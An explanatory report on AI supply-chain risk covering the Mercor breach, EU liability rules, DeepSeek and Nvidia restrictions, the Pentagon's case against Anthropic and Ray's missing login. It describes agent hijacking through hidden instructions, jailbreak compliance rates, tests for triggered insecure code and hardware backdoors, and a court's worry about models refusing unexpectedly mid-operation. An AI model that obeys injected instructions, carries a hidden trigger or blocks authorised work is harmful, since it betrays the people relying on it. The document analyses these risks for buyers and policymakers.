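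Several of the changes affect supply chains. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when they decide whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product. If an attacker exploits a weakness in a home heating system and causes a fire, the manufacturer of the defective system can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. The directive also bars contracts, including terms and conditions, from limiting liability to the injured person.

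The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help a person harmed by a poisoned model, who would be very unlikely to find the backdoor alone.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business that loses income because of a compromised supplier gets nothing from it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data, so people in the position of Mercor's contractors would gain little. In the EU they would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which has its own right to compensation.

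For a business that sells AI products to consumers, the directive mostly adds risk. The business would have to compensate an injured customer and then try to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty component. If that supplier is a small software company, it can ask the business to waive its right to recover the money, so the business may end up bearing a loss that began with the supplier. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. It is less clear how courts will treat a free library from a company that also sells a paid version, as LiteLLM's maker does.

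### A $5 million loss, divided

Suppose a firm pays an AI supplier $500,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. The firm also has a cyber insurance policy with a $2 million limit. An attacker compromises the supplier, and the firm loses $5 million. These terms are invented, but they resemble common ones.

The supplier pays $0.5 million and the insurer pays $2 million. The firm bears the other $2.5 million, half of the loss, although it had both a contract and insurance. It recovers nothing under the new directive, which compensates only individuals.

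| Circumstances | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| The component was free software | $0 | $2 million | $3 million |
| The policy pays only $1 million for widespread events | $0.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| Free software and a widespread event | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |
| $4 million of the loss is future business that neither covers | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $4 million |

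The fourth row is the closest to the LiteLLM attack, and the firm in it has transferred only a fifth of its loss. In the last row, a higher policy limit would be a waste of money, because the firm has only $1 million of losses that anyone will pay for. In the first row, each extra dollar of cover would reduce the loss the firm bears itself.

Better contract terms would reduce the firm's share of the loss. If it had negotiated a cap of three years' fees, the supplier would owe $1.5 million, but the firm would still bear $1.5 million itself. To transfer the whole loss under the original cap, the firm would need $4.5 million of insurance and an insurer willing to treat all of the loss as covered.

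The table also doesn't show when each payment is made. The firm has to pay investigators and lawyers within days, while an insurer may take months to settle and a disputed claim against a supplier can take years. A firm that could raise only $3 million at short notice might fail before it received any of the $2.5 million it was owed.

### Duties, secrets and trust

Some consequences stay with a company regardless of its contracts or insurance. Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This applies even if the breach happened at a supplier that handled data on the organisation's behalf. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, though they can take longer if they need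 to establish what data was stolen. Mercor began notifying individuals on 25 June, about three months after the attack. An insurer can pay for sending these notices, but the company is still answerable to the regulator if they are late, and some countries don't allow insurance to cover the fines.

Money also can't make the labs' secrets or the contractors' data private again. If a competitor has learned how a lab trains its models, it would still know even if Mercor paid the lab, and the lab might never find out who had read the files. Mercor offered the people it notified identity protection from the credit agency TransUnion, which can warn them about fraud, but they can't replace their faces or voices as they could a bank card.

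Keeping secrets away from a supplier works better than seeking compensation after a breach. Mercor says the impact on customers was limited partly because many of them run the work on their own platforms, so much of the material never reached its systems. Customers had to arrange this form of mitigation before the attack.

Lost trust is the hardest loss to price, partly because investors, AI labs and contractors withdraw trust on different terms. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The investors and most of the AI labs evidently still found the company useful. The contractors had much less say, because even those who decided never to work for Mercor again had already handed over their passports.

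## DeepSeek models and Nvidia chips: avoiding a supplier because of its country

Meta stopped working with Mercor because attackers had broken into Mercor's systems. Governments and companies also avoid suppliers because they distrust the supplier's country, even when nobody has shown that the supplier was compromised. In 2025 the United States and several of its allies began barring the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from government systems, and Chinese officials discouraged Chinese companies from using a chip made by the American company Nvidia. No public evidence shows that either supplier had tampered with its product.

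### Using DeepSeek's service and running its model

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. People can use the company's models through its app or programming interface, which send their text to DeepSeek's servers. They can also download the weights and run the models on their own machines, which is why such models are called open-weight.

Sending data to the hosted service is the clearer risk. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The company's ordinary security was also poor. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service within days. Taiwan and Australia then barred it from government use,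 and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers.

A downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model on a well-isolated machine sends nothing to China. The remaining risks are that the model might be easy to manipulate, write bad code or contain a backdoor. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the company did not allow employees to use DeepSeek's app, but Microsoft was already offering the R1 model to customers from its own data centres.

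The main US federal ban is much broader. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have, including other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can ask for exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. The department cited a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). That risk is a good reason to avoid the hosted service, but a weak reason to remove an isolated copy of the model.

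### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the evaluators ran the weights on their own machines, so the results concern the models, not DeepSeek's handling of data.

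Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as agents running leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

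These flaws are serious but don't suggest sabotage, because a developer that spent less on safety training would probably get similar results. Models made outside China can be hijacked too. CAISI helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Moving the furniture shop's assistant from DeepSeek to an American model would reduce the risk of hijacking, but the shop would still need limits on refunds.

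CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is closer to a test for a hidden trigger. The security company gave the R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied one phrase about who the code was for. It tried 121 variations, including leaving the phrase out, and sent each combination of task and variation five times, for 30,250 requests. Another AI model then scored the code for security. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified insecure code with 91% accuracy.

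With no added phrase, 19% of R1's code was insecure. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. R1 gave only 250 answers for each phrase, so the difference is about 20 insecure programs. With 121 phrases, a few would show a difference that large by chance. Chance explains the overall pattern less convincingly, because the phrases that made the code significantly worse included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

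CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. It might then write worse code for them as a side effect. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

### Newer Chinese models

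Two companies, both with something to sell, tested newer Chinese models in 2026.

Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. In its *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the request mentioned a US government agency. Among the other Chinese models, the scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by much less, and the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change.

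Hirundo, which sells software for altering models, compared apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for American and Chinese defence contractors. Luria (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* that the American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable. 三村 (2026) put the rates at 70% for the American contractor's apps and 59% for the Chinese contractor's in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

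| Test | Model | Who the code was for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Nobody specified, then a control system in Tibet | Insecure code rose from 19% to 27.2% |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | Nobody specified, then a US agency | Vulnerability score rose 130% |
| Booz Allen | Kimi K2.5 | The same | No change |
| Booz Allen | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Vulnerability score fell 18% |
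| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | A Chinese, then a US defence contractor | Hackable apps rose from 59% to 70% |

Booz Allen's 130% figure should be treated with some caution. The models refused so many requests that the company could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs listed in its technical appendix. That leaves about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and descriptions of the user. The company found no backdoors in the code and no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose, yet it recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure.

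Hirundo's comparison is fairer because both customers were defence contractors. It also shows that Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable apps most of the time for everyone, so a Chinese contractor would have needed to check the code too. Hirundo says the gap disappeared after it removed the model's political alignment. If so, that supports CrowdStrike's idea of a side effect, though Hirundo has an interest in the result.

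Another Chinese model has done better on security. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 31 publicly known hijacking attacks all failed against the model, which was released in June with open weights. It also withstood more of CAISI's custom attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and warns that the developer's hosted version might behave differently.

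Some official tests, such as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measure how well a model can carry out attacks. The results matter if criminals use the model, but they give a buyer little evidence about whether it is safe to install. Even a model that passes a safety test could still contain a backdoor.

### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, with less computing power than its best chips to comply with US export rules. The US government halted sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip.

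The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who it said considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It presented no technical finding. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not have kill switches because hackers could use them too.

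In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The pressure then spread to products that the backdoor allegation hadn't mentioned. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

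President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told customs agents to block imports of it. Later that month, Reuters reported that the authorities had approved a first batch. In a 2026 study, Booz Allen described several Nvidia chip lines as recent additions to China's restrictions.

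### Why a buyer can hardly rule out a hardware backdoor

A hardware backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone deliberately built into a chip or its firmware. It might be a circuit that shuts the chip down when it receives a particular signal, or a secret key that lets its holder issue commands.

Buyers can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting the chip. Nvidia's H100, which has the same basic design as the H20, contains 80 billion transistors. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the circuits, but this destroys the chip and doesn't prove that the next one is identical. The laboratory would also need Nvidia's confidential design to know what should be there. A firmware update could also introduce a backdoor after the inspection.

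Testing can miss a malicious circuit, just as it can miss a poisoned model, because the tester doesn't know which input triggers it. If a circuit reacts only to one 128-bit number, a machine that tried a trillion numbers every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try all of the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

The owner can limit what a backdoor could do. A graphics processor normally communicates with the outside world through its server, so the owner can monitor or block that traffic. This makes it much harder to steal data or send a shutdown command from abroad, but it wouldn't stop a shutdown set for a particular date or triggered by a number hidden in ordinary data.

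China could also point to a precedent. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how US intelligence officers intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers and installed surveillance tools. A manufacturer's honest denial therefore can't rule out tampering after the product leaves the factory, though the documents are not evidence about the H20.

### How location checks fed the suspicion

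American politicians were worried about chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The White House's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the regulator summoned Nvidia, recommended exploring location checks.

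One method uses a message's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

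Such a check requires a key that the customer can't remove. It needn't reveal the customer's data or be able to turn off the chip, but a government could later require chips to stop working if they failed it. Chinese buyers therefore had reason to worry about future chips and firmware updates, even if Nvidia was telling the truth about the H20. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software based partly on this kind of timing, which customers could choose to install.

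### What switching cost, and the dependencies it created

Many users could give up DeepSeek cheaply in 2025, when CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. That price advantage had mostly gone by the following spring. In CAISI's tests (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It was also about eight months behind the best American models, so a customer who left DeepSeek would often pay more but could get a better model.

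Customers who want to run a model themselves have fewer good substitutes. In a November report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted. Some organisations may therefore replace a DeepSeek model on their own machines with an American hosted service. They would then be sending data to a supplier that could raise its prices or withdraw the service, risks they don't face with weights they have already downloaded.

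Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2025 that the company might sell $2–5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if politics allowed, but it sold about $50 million. Chinese companies had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on other chips. According to the *Financial Times*, DeepSeek tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei in 2025, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. Huawei's chips have improved since, but if most Chinese AI companies come to rely on them, a flaw or shortage at Huawei would affect them all at once.

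### When the banned model is inside another product

A ban on DeepSeek or other Chinese models is easy to apply to an app but hard to apply to a model built into another product. Luria lists Western products built on Chinese models, including the programming tool Cursor, whose coding model is based on Kimi, and Airbnb's customer service, which uses Qwen. The furniture shop could forbid Chinese models and still buy an assistant from a vendor that had adapted and renamed Qwen.

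The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer partly for this reason. They warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing it can take months. The DHS order nominally covers such products, but *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that agencies will struggle to track them. The order also doesn't cover private use.

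A model's country of origin becomes unclear when developers train it on another model's output. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training the American company Meta's Llama model on R1's output. This version often showed stronger biases than R1. A buyer who checked only where the base model came from would have classed it as American. Removing a model also doesn't remove the code it has already written, which may be in use for years.

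An AI bill of materials would help agencies here only if it also named any models whose answers the developer had used for training.

Chinese restrictions have a similar gap, because Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. If those chips contained a backdoor, the companies would still be exposed to it, on machines they don't control.

Avoiding a model also does not protect an organisation from attackers who use it. The House committees cite reports that an intruder used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026.

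### Acting without proof, or protecting an industry

Buyers can justify avoiding a supplier without proof of tampering. Suppose an agency could replace a model for an extra $100,000 a year, and a hidden backdoor would cost it $50 million. Replacing the model is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. No test could show that the risk was below that level. A government may also be able to force a supplier to cooperate later, so a clean product today is only partly reassuring.

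The House committees add that delay is expensive. Congress's intelligence committee warned about the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. This is a good argument for deciding early, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since the cost of removing equipment doesn't show that anyone had tampered with it. Models can also be easier to replace than phone masts, particularly if a company reaches them through a gateway and hasn't built its products around one model.

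The case that these bans are trade policy rests partly on what officials have said and done. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Booz Allen justifies a US ban partly on the grounds that China already excludes American models, which is an argument about reciprocity rather than safety. The House committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Chinese officials extended their restrictions to chips they hadn't accused of containing backdoors, while promoting domestic chips.

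Both motives are probably present in both countries. It is better to judge a ban by how well it matches the danger. The DHS order names DeepSeek, but the largest effect in the 2026 coding tests was in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. A rule based on security would set the same tests for every supplier and distinguish hosted services from isolated copies. It might still exclude Chinese models from the most sensitive work, where even a small chance of sabotage is too much. China could reasonably keep American chips out of its military for the same reason.

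The furniture shop has much less at stake. It has good reason not to send customers' addresses to DeepSeek's servers. But if it runs a Chinese model on its own isolated machine, checks the code the model writes and caps refunds, switching to an American model would mainly reduce the chance of hijacking. A newer Chinese model might also reduce that chance.

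## The Pentagon and Claude: excluding a supplier by law

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused to let the military use them for two purposes. Unlike the bans on DeepSeek, the exclusion had nothing to do with the supplier's country.

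### From a contract dispute to a designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users later allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike on its own. The Pentagon raised no security objection to these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

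That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

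Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, had also written the risk assessment. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March.

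### Two laws and two courts

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in response to fears that attackers could reach military systems through the global technology industry. It passed the other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in 2018.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary, to protect national security systems | The head of an agency, to protect its information technology |
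| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Less intrusive measures | Official must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not part of the procedure | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
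| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Under both laws, the interference must also have a harmful aim or effect, such as surveillance or stopping the system from working.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a § 4713 exclusion. In San Francisco, it challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's announcement and Hegseth's announcement. Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

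The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic despite the company's win in California.

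### The majority: a model that might not work when needed

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things. These restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. A dispute then arose over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

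*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes the majority's view that balancing the risks is up to the president and the secretary. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. It found the procedure fair because Anthropic received prompt notice and could then contest the decision.

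The statutory argument depends heavily on the word "manipulate". If manipulating a product can include openly designing it to refuse some tasks, § 4713 covers Anthropic. If the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the same sentence, it probably doesn't. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also uses a dictionary, citing the Oxford English Dictionary on "malice", "manipulation" and "sabotage".

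Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges disagreed over the definition of a supply chain risk. Its summary states that Henderson argued Anthropic did meet the definition, but it almost certainly omits a "not", since that argument would have supported the majority. Henderson had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

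### The California judge: no sign of a saboteur

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.

The government's technical case had also changed. Michael warned in a four-page risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to deploy it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

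Lin found that claim hard to believe. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security days before declaring it a threat, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The risk assessment also included a complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism.

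The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if the problem were speech. The timing fits both accounts. Hegseth's threat came before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the contract mattered, but it also came after weeks of press coverage of the dispute, so speech may have mattered too. The text of the risk assessment is better evidence, and makes it hard to argue that speech was irrelevant.

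Lin also faulted the way Hegseth reached the decision. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the government's records contain no discussion of any. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which measures he considered, and Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't include that explanation. Anthropic similarly argued under § 4713 that the Pentagon could have used narrower purchasing restrictions or operational controls. One less intrusive measure was available, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

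The rulings on the two statutes could both be right, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But that difference in wording can't explain why the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. The courts also seem to have interpreted the earlier incidents differently. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the dispute over the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a contractor, but the company took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

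### Appeals since the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring any evidence of bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about urgency, and that the majority wrongly excused this as a harmless error.

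On 20 November, when the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases are weak evidence for the forecast, since appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing.

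The government appealed against Lin's March order on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

### What removal required, and whether it happened

Hegseth's announcement would have forced every military contractor to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for unrelated business. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The removal order was narrower, but it still covered all Pentagon systems and networks and directed officials to write the ban into current and future contracts.

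Government lawyers then described a much narrower ban to the California court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the § 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. In their account, a contractor could still use Claude in work for other customers, and even, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

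Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin struck down. Section 4713 also lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, and the majority referred to use of Claude by the Pentagon "or its contractors". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. A contractor that had used Claude to write part of a product might not know whether it had to replace the code.

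Some civilian agencies removed Anthropic's products on Trump's order. The Treasury had withdrawn the company's models by the end of the first week, and several Commerce Department offices removed its products in early March. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the order later in March.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon had finished removing Claude when the 180 days ended at the beginning of September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April. In early September Michael insisted that the label still applied to both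 the department and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### Is an open limit the same kind of risk as sabotage?

The best argument that it is concerns the consequences for the person who depends on the system. If a model stops working during a battle, they are the same whether a foreign agent planted a trigger or the supplier trained the model to refuse. Anthropic trains Claude partly on broad principles, so even the company can't be sure how it will respond in untested situations. A supplier that objects to a use also has a motive to build its objection into the next version, and the buyer can't find it by reading the weights. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception, which no commander would want to do under fire.

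The best argument against treating a supplier's stated limits as sabotage is that sabotage depends on secrecy. A buyer who knows about a limit can negotiate, use another product for the prohibited task, or decline to buy. If the furniture shop's vendor forbids it from using the assistant to decide who gets credit, the shop knows this before it signs. The shop would have no such warning if the vendor's software secretly sent customers' addresses to a thief.

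Testing is also better at finding ordinary refusals than sabotage. If a model wrongly refuses one military request in 1,000, a tester who tries 3,000 varied requests has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The same tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. They could also miss refusals that occur only in conditions the tester didn't think to try, which is a worry in war.

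Much of the disagreement comes from confusing contract terms with refusals trained into the model. The disputed restrictions were contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. A contract term can lead to an argument or a lawsuit, but it can't stop a deployed model. The majority's fear of a sudden shutdown applies to trained refusals. These can be dangerous, but unless someone intends harm, they are closer to a flaw than to a compromise, and the usual remedies are testing and a second supplier.

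The Pentagon could reasonably avoid Claude on these grounds. If it wants autonomous weapons, it needs a model whose maker will support them, and Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose one. The government said it went further because ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin replied that existing rules can exclude subcontractors, and that the risk assessment hadn't mentioned this problem.

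Using a sabotage law against a company that openly states limits on its model's use also gives suppliers a reason to be less open. A company that doubts its model is safe for some military task could lose its government business by writing that doubt into a contract. If it kept quiet, the Pentagon would face fewer contractual limits but have less warning of where the model might fail.

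## Ray: a known weakness accepted by its maker

Anyscale, the American company that maintains the AI software Ray, said openly that Ray had no login. Users had to keep strangers away from it themselves. The Pentagon knew about the limits Anthropic had openly stated, but many of the people who installed Ray apparently didn't know about this one.

Training or running a large model can take more computing power than one machine has. Ray is free software that divides the work among a cluster of machines. Its users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against attacks on running software. Ray gets about 15 million downloads a month, according to *ray* on pepy.tech, while LiteLLM can get that many in a week.

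Engineers submit programs, called jobs, to Ray through a control interface next to its web dashboard. Until late 2025, Ray did not check who submitted a job, so anyone who could reach the interface over a network could run any program on the cluster. The CVE catalogue of software flaws lists this weakness as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Attackers exploited a weakness on users' own machines that was already in Ray when Anyscale published it. Nobody had tampered with the software, so this was not a supply chain compromise. Signatures and installation delays, which can help against tampering, would have made no difference. The weakness could still lead to a compromise further downstream. On exposed clusters, Oligo found Hugging Face credentials that would let a thief replace models that other people download.

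### Why Anyscale left it in place

In late 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale, Ray's maker, fixed four. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published on 30 November, argued that the fifth was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray's purpose is to run the code it receives, so anyone with legitimate access can already run any code. The network around the cluster therefore has to keep unauthorised users out.

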